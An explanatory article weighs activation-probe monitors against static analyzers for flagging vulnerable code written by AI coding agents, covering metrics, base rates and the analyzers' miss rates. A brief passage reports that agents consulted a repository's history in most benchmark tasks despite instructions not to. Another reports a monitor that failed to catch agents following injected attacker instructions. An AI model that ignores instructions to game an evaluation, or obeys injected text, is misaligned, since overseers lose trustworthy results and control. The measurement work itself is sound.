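# Could a model's internal activations flag insecure code from AI agents better than static analyzers?

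## What are static analyzers and activation monitors, and how is either one scored?

Coding agents are language models that plan programming tasks, edit files and run tools with little supervision. They write code faster than people can review it, and some of it is insecure because it contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The established automatic check is the static analyzer, a program that examines source code without running it and warns about possible flaws. A newer proposal is the activation monitor, which searches a language model's activations for a pattern associated with vulnerable code. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes code.

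One short function shows how differently the two work. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a web page that looks up an account by name, and the agent writes this in Python:

```python
def find_account(request):
    name = request.GET.get("name")
    query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '%s'" % name
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
        return cursor.fetchall()
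```

Line 3 inserts the visitor's input unchanged into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. Typing `anna` returns Anna's row, but typing `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row, so the page returns the whole table. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaw types.

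The fix is to leave the placeholder in the query and pass the name to the database library separately, as in `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = %s", [name])`. The library then treats the name as data. But GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* includes a vulnerable version that also passes the name separately but keeps quotation marks around the `%s`. A detector may therefore have to distinguish safe code from vulnerable code that differs by only two characters.

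### What a static analyzer does with the function

The simplest analyzers match patterns. For example, the Python analyzer Bandit has a rule, *B608*, that matches strings that look like SQL and are built from parts. It would flag line 3 with low confidence. If the agent had built the string inside the call to `execute`, the confidence would be medium. The rule does not check where `name` comes from, so the warning would still appear if the program took `name` from its own fixed settings instead of from a visitor, even though the line would then be harmless.

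More elaborate analyzers track how data moves through a program. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) explains how the company's analyzer, CodeQL, does this. The tool parses the code into a tree, works out the order in which the statements can run, and looks for a path from a source (a place where untrusted input enters, here `request.GET`) to a sink (an operation that is dangerous with untrusted input, here `cursor.execute`). Plain data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would stop at line 3, where the program builds a new string. Taint tracking also marks everything derived from the input as tainted. The taint passes from `name` to `query` and reaches the sink on line 5, so the analyzer issues a warning.

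If the path runs through a sanitizer, a function that makes input harmless, the analyzer stops tracing it. This works only for sanitizers on the analyzer's list, so one that a team wrote itself will trigger a false warning. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* also mentions difficulties with library functions whose source code is unavailable and calls whose target depends on what happens at run time. If the agent had put line 2 in one function and the rest in another, only a slower "global" analysis would connect them.

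No algorithm can decide common properties of programs in every case, and exact techniques do not scale, so static analyzers must approximate (Beller, Bholanath and colleagues, 2016, *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*). The approximations produce both false positives (warnings about defects that do not exist) and false negatives (real defects that the tools miss).

### What an activation monitor does with it

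A language model is a neural network, a large set of arithmetic operations whose settings are learned from text. It splits the function into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer of the network then recomputes every token's list using information from other tokens. These lists are the activations. Programmers don't choose what the numbers represent, but after several layers the list for `execute` can depend on how line 3 built the query. A monitor tries to use that information.

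The instrument for this is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, here "vulnerable", from the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the standard recipe. The plainest version, a linear probe, computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the list of numbers for token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Say there were a single token with three activations, 0.2, −1.0 and 0.7, that the weights were 1, −0.5 and 2, and that $b$ were zero. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.4 = 2.1, and the score comes out at 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8 the monitor raises an alarm; with a threshold of 0.95 it does not.

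Training adjusts a probe's weights so that its scores fit the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes for four types of flaw, including SQL injection, on pairs of Python functions from before and after a security fix.

Some researchers look for a feature instead, a direction in the activations that responds to one recognisable concept. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, find a candidate direction by averaging the activations of many vulnerable functions and subtracting the average for the fixed versions. A new function's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The researchers' interpretation of which concept a direction represents can be wrong. A direction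 that separates vulnerable from safe functions in one dataset might actually track the functions' length or subject.

In the activations Melo and colleagues examined, vulnerable and safe functions overlap, so no threshold on a linear score separates them completely. A lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. The basic monitor also gives a developer less information, because it outputs one number per function, while CodeQL's SQL injection rule reports the path the data takes from source to sink.

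### Writer models and reader models

The activations can come from the model that writes the code (the writer model) or from a second model that only reads the finished code (the reader model).

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) applies linear probes to the model that writes the code, with one probe for each type of vulnerability. The probes score the model's internal state at the latest token, and the method alters that state when a probe indicates risk. Monitoring the writing model takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues make this argument for the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models, though those probes look for users seeking help with cyberattacks rather than for insecure code. The drawback is that the most widely used coding agents are closed, so their customers receive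 only the text and can't monitor the activations.

This is why Wiryadi starts from a reader. A team can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, over whatever the agent has written, and probe that. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, describe a more elaborate reader:

1. For each new function, a program assembles a prompt that contains the function, the places that call it, a description of how an attacker might reach that part of the software, and the warnings of Semgrep, a static analyzer.
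2. An open-weight model processes the prompt once, writes no answer, and stops at the deepest of four layers that the probe uses.
3. The probe takes the activations of the function's own tokens and turns them into one risk score.

All this takes about a second per function. REVA also shows that the two approaches can be combined, since the model's input includes the analyzer's warnings.

Evidence about readers does not carry over to writers, or vice versa. A writer's activations can reflect the developer's request, the files the agent has opened and perhaps the next line of code, so a probe might in principle detect a flaw before it is written. A reader gets only the finished code and any context supplied with it, but it works equally well on code from a closed agent or a person. Success in telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version with a probe on a reader does not show whether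 anything similar happens inside a model while it makes the mistake. Experiments can also mix the two. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* trained its probes on existing vulnerable and secure samples, then applied them to a model as it wrote code.

### Scoring a detector on 1,000 functions

Whichever detector a team runs, it ends up with some functions that have an alarm and some that do not. Suppose coding agents have written 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a detector produces the following result (all the numbers are invented):

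| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of checked functions that are vulnerable (50 of 1,000, or 5%). The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of safe functions that it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). About 70% of the alarms are false, even though the detector flags only 10% of safe functions, because safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones 19 to 1.

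Plain accuracy hides this, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 950 of the 1,000 functions correctly, while the detector in the table classifies only 895 correctly. In *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings*, a survey of 130 papers, Guo, Tan and colleagues (2023) therefore consider accuracy of little value when one class is much larger than the other.

The make-up of the test set matters just as much. Many test sets contain vulnerable programs and their repaired versions in nearly equal numbers. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues (2015) observe in *Evaluating Bug Finders* that a tool that flags everything in such a set has a precision of 50%. (On the 1,000 functions above it would have 5%.) To correct for this, they use a measure they call discrimination, which credits a tool only if it flags the flaw and doesn't give the same warning on the repaired code.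 Researchers who work with probes also use paired tests like this, some harder than others. Wiryadi counts how often the vulnerable function scores higher than its repaired version. Lbath and Amini also count how often both versions get the right label, which is harder because the threshold has to fall between the two scores.

An analyzer can also be credited with a detection for a warning that has nothing to do with the vulnerability. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) counts a detection if the analyzer issues at least one relevant warning anywhere in the files that a security fix changed. In one version of HAProxy, an open-source network program, the warning concerned an overflow check that the fix left alone. It appeared both before and after the fix, so it was counted as one detection and one false alarm. A high probe score may likewise be unrelated to the vulnerability.

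AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold, as a table like the one above does. It is the chance that a random vulnerable function scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The 1,000 functions contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. With no ties, an AUROC of 0.9 would mean that the vulnerable function scores higher in 42,750 of them.

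AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it is a poor guide to how well their alarms will perform. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor meant to predict whether an agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in its input. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen beforehand to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Gao labels the test too small because it fell short of a preset minimum of 40 cases. Still, if the cases are independent, catching none of 38 would be unlikely if the true detection rate were much above 8%. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss these cases because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few safe cases with the highest scores.

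Gao also shows why it matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per check or per task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe task is about 40%.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

In statistics, the false positive rate is the same as the false-alarm rate, the share of safe items that get flagged. In papers on static analysis, the term often means the share of warnings that are false, which is one minus precision. The detector in the table has a false positive rate of 10% by the first definition and 70% by the second.

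Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, report a false positive rate of about 76% at the Chinese technology company Tencent, meaning that 328 of 433 warnings were false. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) gives an average of 80.3% for analyzers of the Rust programming language, apparently also as a share of warnings. *Revelio* (2026), which covers AI agents that hunt for vulnerabilities, defines its rate as the fraction of claimed vulnerabilities that are invalid. Work on probes generally uses the statistical sense, as Lbath and Amini do, but Tang and colleagues use it for static analyzers too. Delaitre and colleagues call precision the "true-positive rate", which usually means the detection rate, so it is safest to check the denominator used in each paper.

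The difference can reverse a comparison. REVA's best single-model version has a false positive rate of 40%, which is lower than Tencent's 76%, but about 93% of its alarms would be false on the 1,000 functions in the table. Half of its test set was vulnerable, so its accuracy of 60% implies that it flagged about 60% of the vulnerable functions. At those rates, it would raise 30 correct alarms and 380 false ones. This estimate may be too harsh, because the safe functions in the test were repaired versions of vulnerable ones, and ordinary safe code could well be easier. The Tencent figure can't be converted to a false positive rate, because the dataset contains only warnings and doesn't count the safe code that passed without one.

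## How often is code written by AI agents insecure?

Published estimates of how often AI agents write insecure code range from about 1% to well over half. The lowest come from everyday changes to public projects, and the highest from tasks that researchers chose because a programmer had once made a security mistake on them. Some studies count pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject), while others count tasks or groups of tasks. The studies also use different methods to decide what is vulnerable.

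Whatever share of AI-written code is insecure, the amount of AI-written code is growing fast. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI use in 10.3% of the pull requests submitted to about 1,000 repositories in the first quarter of 2026, and in 16.8% in the second quarter. These figures exclude AI use that leaves no trace. In the projects covered by *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), the AI share of activity, excluding simple bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. At Google, agents generate 75% of new code, according to a company statement cited in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

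### Functions, pull requests and tasks

The rate of insecure code depends on whether it is measured per function or per pull request. If 1% of the functions an agent writes are vulnerable and the flaws occur independently, a pull request with 20 new functions has an 18% chance of containing at least one flaw. Real flaws probably cluster, which would lower the pull request rate somewhat.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's score depends on whether tasks or vulnerabilities are counted. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: fill in the affected functions, write the affected files, and rebuild a larger part of the repository. The withheld code averaged 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines respectively. The instructions describe only what the software should do. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's code works, and replay an attack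 on it. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, passed both kinds of test on 25.1% of the 450 tasks. But if a vulnerability counts as avoided only when the same agent passes all three of its tasks, the best score is 12%.

The agents' code did not become less secure as the tasks grew, which seems to contradict the arithmetic above. This is probably because each attack targets one known flaw, however much code the agent writes, so any other flaws in a 4,000-line solution go uncounted.

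Probes usually score single functions, but none of the studies discussed here reports what share of all the functions an agent writes is vulnerable. They report rates for larger units of code, so the rate per function is probably lower.

### Tasks where a programmer had already slipped

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from the history of open-source Python projects. They started with more than 20,000 commits (saved changes) that fixed vulnerabilities, and kept those that also changed the project's tests. For each commit, they took the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had a language model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested must then write the missing feature. The project's ordinary tests check whether the agent's code works, and the tests that came with the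 fix check whether it has the old vulnerability.

The result was 186 tasks covering 79 types of flaw. SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model edit and run code, produced working solutions for 57.0% of them with the model Claude 4 Sonnet. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure, so 79.3% of the working ones were insecure.

One of its failures was on a password-checking function in Django, a framework for building websites. When a password is missing or unusable, the safe version performs a fake check so that the response always takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could time the responses and learn which usernames exist. The code works, and taint tracking would probably miss the flaw because it follows where data goes, not how long a response takes.

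When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of its code that was secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell to 55.4%.

Newer agents do much better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs a public leaderboard on a 200-task version of SusVibes, where the prompt asks agents to follow security best practices. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for secure code, and GPT-6 Astra 82.1% and 34.1%. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 89 (57%) were insecure.

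In April, the best secure score was 17.3%, according to *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), the post that launched the leaderboard. Not all of the rise since then is progress, because Endor Labs also revised its scoring. The 17.3% came from a March run of GPT-5.4, and by June, after the revision, the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) listed what appears to be the same run at 21.8%.

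Compagna also writes that about 83% of the code agents generate contains vulnerabilities. This figure seems to be 100% minus the best secure score, which would count code that doesn't work as vulnerable. GPT-5.4 produced working code for 62.6% of the tasks in that run, and about 72% of that working code was insecure.

Another weakness of a benchmark made from public history is that the answers are public too. Compagna found that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had looked in the repository's saved history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Models may also remember fixes from their training. Endor Labs removes the solutions it identifies as copied or memorized, which changes the ranking. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) shows that Claude Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if memorized solutions were left in.

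Security also depends on the software around the model. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29% for security in the coding tool Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and tool, and may change if a team changes either one.

For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further back in a project's history than Zhao and colleagues. They traced each vulnerability to the commit that introduced it, then gave agents the repository as it stood just before that commit and a description of what the programmer had set out to do. The 105 tasks are in C and C++ and involve memory-safety errors, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 23.8%, so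 about half of its working solutions were insecure.

These benchmarks measure how often an agent avoids a mistake known to be easy to make. They can't show that agents are more careless than people, because the tasks were chosen from places where human-written code was vulnerable. The original programmers would therefore score zero for security.

Veracode, which sells code scanning, tests language models on 80 coding tasks covering four programming languages and four categories of vulnerability, without giving any security guidance. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models introduced a vulnerability in about 44% of the tasks. The average pass rate had barely moved, from 55% to 56%, and the best of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Both Veracode and Endor Labs benefit commercially from alarming numbers, although Endor Labs' results improved quickly during 2026. Both trends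 can be true, because an average over many models can stay flat while the best ones improve.

### Changes to ordinary repositories

Results differ for the pull requests that agents actually submit. Three studies use the same collection, AIDev, which contains nearly a million agent pull requests from 2025, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). Their data overlap, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

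*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents with people by searching the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that suggest any of eight types of flaw, such as a password written into the code. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Much of the gap comes from passwords and other credentials, which turned up in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

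The agents differed more from each other than from people. Cursor had the lowest rate (1.6%) and Claude Code the highest (9.5%). But the Claude Code figure comes from only 241 pull requests, which typically changed 495 lines, compared with 52 to 96 for the other groups. More lines give more chances for a match, so size may explain much of the difference. The data end in July 2025, several model generations ago.

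Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, studied 4,762 "silent" pull requests, which maintainers had accepted or rejected without discussion. They ran the static analyzer Semgrep on each Python project before and after the change. In 98.53% of cases, the number of vulnerabilities Semgrep reported stayed the same.

The 98.53% figure is based on net change, so a pull request that adds one flaw and removes another counts as no change. It therefore doesn't mean that 98.53% of the pull requests were secure. Among the rejected pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, for example, 4.69% introduced a flaw that lets input run as code, and 4.69% fixed one. Codex also wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, so the study provides little evidence about other agents.

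The rate is higher when the work concerns security. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied 675 agent pull requests that dealt with security, for example by fixing a vulnerability. Semgrep reported at least one new problem in 104 of them (15.4%). More than a third of the individual findings were inefficient regular expressions, which are text-search patterns that an attacker may be able to make run very slowly. These are usually less serious than injection flaws.

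Part of the reason these rates are so much lower than the benchmark rates must be that most changes offer little opportunity for a security mistake. For example, an agent that fixes a typo in the documentation can't introduce an SQL injection vulnerability. Kraishan also suggests that people may give agents small, well-specified jobs. The tools may also have missed more vulnerabilities.

### The code that is already there

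The same agent can also write insecure code at very different rates in different repositories. Sun and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing only the code around it. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, they removed a piece of code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in only one version of each pair.

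The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure surroundings, on average across five models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The researchers judged each solution by building the program and running an input known to trigger the flaw, so these figures don't depend on a static analyzer.

The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. This makes sense because the C and C++ tasks required agents to work with the surrounding code and the web tasks did not. Warning agents not to copy bugs reduced the problem in the C and C++ projects but did not remove it.

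Twenty pairs is a small sample, and Sun and colleagues chose places where copying was likely. Still, the experiment suggests that a team with an old, flawed codebase should expect a higher rate of insecure code than a team with a clean codebase, even if both use the same agent.

### Who decides that code is vulnerable

Several of these rates come from static analyzers, so they leave out flaws the analyzers miss and include their false alarms. Hasan and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues both used Semgrep. Veracode used its own static analyzer for the 2025 edition of its report, and describes its method as consistent over the years. Kraishan's text patterns are simpler than most analyzers. They match SQL commands built inside a database call, so they would probably miss the `find_account` function, which builds the command two lines earlier. One early pattern flagged ordinary import statements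 as a file-access flaw, which inflated that category about 150-fold before he corrected it.

Chen and colleagues ran an attack program to test for the original vulnerability, then used Semgrep to look for new ones. They labeled code with a new warning "suspicious" instead of vulnerable. When they checked a sample of 120 flagged programs by hand, 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% were fine. Averaged over all the agents, 11.6% of solutions worked and were secure, and another 4.9% failed only because Semgrep had flagged them.

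If Semgrep's warnings were as reliable in Rabbi and colleagues' study as in the same audit, about 2% to 8% of the study's pull requests would contain a real problem, rather than 15.4%, depending on whether the "risky" cases count. This is only a guess, because the languages and types of flaw differ. It also leaves out the problems Semgrep missed, which would raise the estimate.

Tests that run the code have the opposite weakness, because each test covers only the flaws its designers had in mind. When an attack succeeds, though, the flaw is almost certainly real. SusVibes, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* and the experiments by Sun and colleagues all use such tests. A test can also reject a safe solution because it was written for one particular implementation. Zhao and colleagues reviewed their security tests by hand for this reason, and Endor Labs leaves its strictest tasks out of the scores.

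A base rate measured with Semgrep excludes flaws that Semgrep can't detect. This matters when comparing static analyzers with activation monitors, because those are the flaws a second kind of detector would need to find.

### Three base rates: 1%, 10% and 50%

No single base rate fits all agent-written code, but 1%, 10% and 50% cover most of the range. These rates are illustrative, and they matter because the base rate strongly affects what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct. Each is a rate per change or task, not per function.

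It is plausible that about 1% of the routine changes AI agents make to popular public projects are insecure. In Hasan and colleagues' study, only 1.47% of pull requests changed the number of reported vulnerabilities, and some of those lowered it. Kraishan's figure of 2.9% is higher, but it counts suspicious patterns, many of which may be harmless. Both figures could be too low if the tools missed many vulnerabilities.

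A reasonable estimate is that 10% of agents' changes are insecure when the changes are large or touch security-sensitive code. This is between Rabbi and colleagues' 15.4% and the 2% to 8% that a manual check might confirm, and close to Kraishan's 9.5% for Claude Code's unusually large pull requests. It roughly matches GPT-5.6 Sol's 9% failure rate in Sun and colleagues' secure C and C++ projects, although those tasks were harder than everyday work.

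A 50% rate of insecure code fits features where a particular mistake is easy to make and the request doesn't warn against it. Fable 5.1 left the flaw in 57% of its working SusVibes solutions, the models in Veracode's tests failed 44% of the time, and about half of the best agent's working code in *SecureVibeBench* failed on security. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of the time when the surrounding code was insecure. For some of this work, 50% may be too low. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, at least 65% of the working solutions from Claude Fable 5, the most secure agent tested, were vulnerable.

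## How much do static analyzers miss, and how many of their warnings are false?

In tests on real vulnerabilities, the best single analyzer misses between about half and nearly nine in ten of them, depending on the programming language and what the researchers count as a detection. People who check the warnings by hand often find that about three-quarters are false or unrelated to the vulnerability being tested. An activation monitor could catch some of the vulnerabilities that analyzers miss, but a smaller share of its warnings would have to be false.

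### Why no analyzer can be exact

Static analyzers have to approximate because of Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. A program that runs a long calculation and then puts a visitor's input into an SQL command is vulnerable only if the calculation finishes. A tool that always judged such programs correctly could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. In doubtful cases, an analyzer's designers have to choose between false warnings and misses.

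PMD, an analyzer for Java, has a rule that warns when a program opens a database resource without closing it. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a false warning from this rule. The program did close the resource, after using the library function `nonNull()` to check that it existed. The rule didn't cover that function, so PMD treated the closing line as unreachable. Writing the same check as `!= null` made the warning go away.

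*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a path traversal flaw that one of CodeQL's rules misses. In path traversal, an attacker uses `../` in a file name to get out of the folder a program is supposed to stay in. The rule treats a file name as safe once the program has checked or cleaned it in any way, so it gives no warning if the program deletes every `../` from the name. But an attacker can type `..././`, which becomes `../` when the program deletes the `../` in the middle.

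Companies that sell static analyzers tend to accept that their tools will miss some bugs. *A few billion lines of code later*, an account of the analyzer Coverity by the people who built it, reports that researchers were still arguing around 2000 about whether this was acceptable, and that it has since become almost the norm in commercial products.

Some errors are unavoidable in theory, but most have more ordinary causes. Cui and colleagues studied 350 errors that the developers of PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube had confirmed and fixed. In 36% of them, the rule left out a case it should have covered, and in another 29% it didn't handle some feature of Java or one of its libraries. For example, one PMD rule flagged the condition `a > 8` but not `a > 3 + 5`.

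Of the 350 errors, 270 were false warnings and 80 were misses. These counts don't measure how often the analyzers are wrong, and they probably understate the misses, because users see false warnings but rarely notice missing ones. When Cui and colleagues searched for new errors with an automatic test, 12 of the 14 they found were misses.

### Misses on known flaws

To count misses, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, used 594 bugs that developers had fixed in 15 Java projects. They ran three popular analyzers, Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs, on the code from before each fix and got 5,247 warnings. An automatic filter kept the 153 warnings that were on lines the fix changed or that disappeared after it. The researchers checked those by hand and found that the tools had detected 27 of the bugs, or 4.5%.

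Reading the warnings made a big difference. In one case, the bug was that a method multiplied numbers without checking their size. Error Prone flagged the method, but only for an unrelated problem, a missing `@Override` label. An earlier study that didn't read the warnings credited analyzers with finding 50% to 95% of bugs, according to Habib and Pradel, and one of its tools flagged up to 57% of all lines.

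Habib and Pradel also looked at 20 of the missed bugs and judged 14 to be specific to the application, such as a special case that the programmer forgot, which no general rule would catch. The study measured only misses. Because it covered bugs of every kind, 4.5% is probably too low an estimate of the detection rate for security flaws, which follow more regular patterns. But tools also miss many bugs that they have rules for. In *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors*, five Java tools together found 30 of 102 errors in which a program tried to use an object that didn't exist.

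Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested security flaws directly. They ran five free analyzers and one commercial one on 27 C and C++ programs with 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities. By the most generous count, a tool found a vulnerability if it issued any warning in at least one affected function. The commercial tool did best and still missed 47%. When it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of flaw, it missed 80%. (CodeQL's results are worse than they should be, because it produced no output for one set of programs after more than two weeks, and the researchers scored it zero on the 59 vulnerabilities there.)

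Li and colleagues found even higher miss rates in Java. They tested seven free tools on 165 real programs, each with one known vulnerability, and counted it as found only if the tool gave a warning of the right type in a vulnerable method. The best tool, Horusec, found 21 of the 165 (12.7%). Counting any warning in a vulnerable method, as Lipp and colleagues did in their generous version, would raise that to 46 (28%).

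The same seven tools did much better on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 artificial test cases, about half of them vulnerable. Contrast scored highest there, with 84.4% on F1, a measure that combines detection rate and precision, but it found just one of the 165 vulnerabilities in the real programs.

One reason for the gap is that in the artificial cases, the input often goes directly to the dangerous operation. In one of the real programs, one method stored a file path in an object and another used it later, so an analyzer had to connect the two methods to find the flaw. SpotBugs with a security add-on and CodeQL each found all the artificial path traversal flaws but only about 17% of the real ones.

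Li and colleagues also examined the 117 vulnerabilities that all seven tools missed. They judged that 24 were hard for any static analyzer to find, for example because the program could use up too much memory or time. Another 3 were of a type that no tool had a rule for. The other 90 were of types that the tools' rules were supposed to cover, but the rules were too simple.

All these miss rates may be too high for newly written code. A flaw that a developer's analyzer catches before release usually never becomes a public vulnerability, so these collections consist of flaws that got past whatever checks the projects used. An agent's first draft has not been through any checks, so it may contain more of the simple mistakes that analyzers are good at finding.

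### False and irrelevant warnings

False warnings are harder to count in real code, because a warning that matches no known vulnerability may point to a real one that nobody has found yet. As a rough substitute, Lipp and colleagues reported the share of functions each tool flagged. Only 223 of the 55,203 functions in the programs they used (0.4%) contained any part of a known vulnerability.

Their comparisons between tools suggest that the commercial analyzer flagged around 15% of all functions. That would be about 8,000 functions for roughly 100 detected vulnerabilities, or 80 functions to read for each vulnerability. Some of the flagged functions may contain unreported flaws, but it would take a great many to lower that ratio much.

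*An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) measured both misses and irrelevant warnings on the kind of code a reviewer sees. It tested five free analyzers on 815 commits that had helped introduce 319 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The best, Flawfinder, issued a warning in a vulnerable function for 52% of the commits. CodeQL did so for 46%, but for only 11% if the warning also had to name the right broad type of flaw.

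The researchers then read a sample of 400 warnings, all from functions known to be vulnerable. Only 7% described the vulnerability and pointed to a relevant line. Another 17% got either the problem or the line right, and 76% were unrelated to the vulnerability. Many of the apparent detections were therefore coincidences, and the true miss rate must be well above 48%. An unrelated warning may describe another real problem, so 76% isn't exactly the share of false warnings. Because the sample came only from vulnerable functions, warnings in ordinary code are probably correct even less often.

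Another way to find coincidental warnings is to run the analyzer again after the fix. When Li and colleagues did this with their Java programs, the seven tools still reported the vulnerability in 41 of the 72 cases where they had detected it. CodeQL still reported it in 5 of 11 cases, and SpotBugs with its security add-on in 16 of 17. In these cases, the tools' rules had apparently matched something the fix didn't change.

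Guo and colleagues cite an early finding that between 30% and 100% of an analyzer's warnings can be false, and Cui and colleagues cite a study in which 96% were. The 76% at Tencent is in the upper part of the 30% to 100% range. These figures depend on the tool, which rules are switched on, and whether a correct warning about something trivial counts as false.

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown flaws by writing the test programs themselves. For *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025), security experts wrote 250 short C programs, six vulnerable and four safe for each of 25 types of flaw. This let the researchers measure both misses and false alarms. The 13 static analyzers raised many false alarms. ESBMC, a formal verification tool that searches mathematically for a way to make the program fail, raised few, but it could not detect flaws such as SQL injection and weak cryptography.

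The programs in *CASTLE* average 42 lines, and 60% of them are vulnerable, so precision measured on this set would be a poor guide to precision on ordinary code. Results from short programs may not hold for large ones either. The *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI report* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, found that the tools' effectiveness varied significantly with the test case and with the bug's class and complexity.

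### What a second analyzer adds

Different analyzers often find different flaws. Of the 27 bugs that Habib and Pradel's three tools detected, only four turned up in the results of more than one tool. Running several tools therefore increases detection:

| Study | What counts as a detection | Best single tool | Tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | Any warning in an affected function | 53% | 70% |
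| Lipp and colleagues | Right class of flaw, in every affected function | 20% | 31% |
| Charoenwet and colleagues | Any warning in a vulnerable function | 52% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | Right type of flaw, in a vulnerable method | 12.7% | 29.1% |

The combined figures still leave many vulnerabilities undetected, and they come with more warnings. In the first row, the best combination detected 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, and flagged an additional 15% of all functions. That is about 8,300 functions, or more than 240 for each extra vulnerability. (The paper's summary gives the gain from combining tools as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those seem to be numbers of vulnerabilities. The detailed results give 11 to 17 points.)

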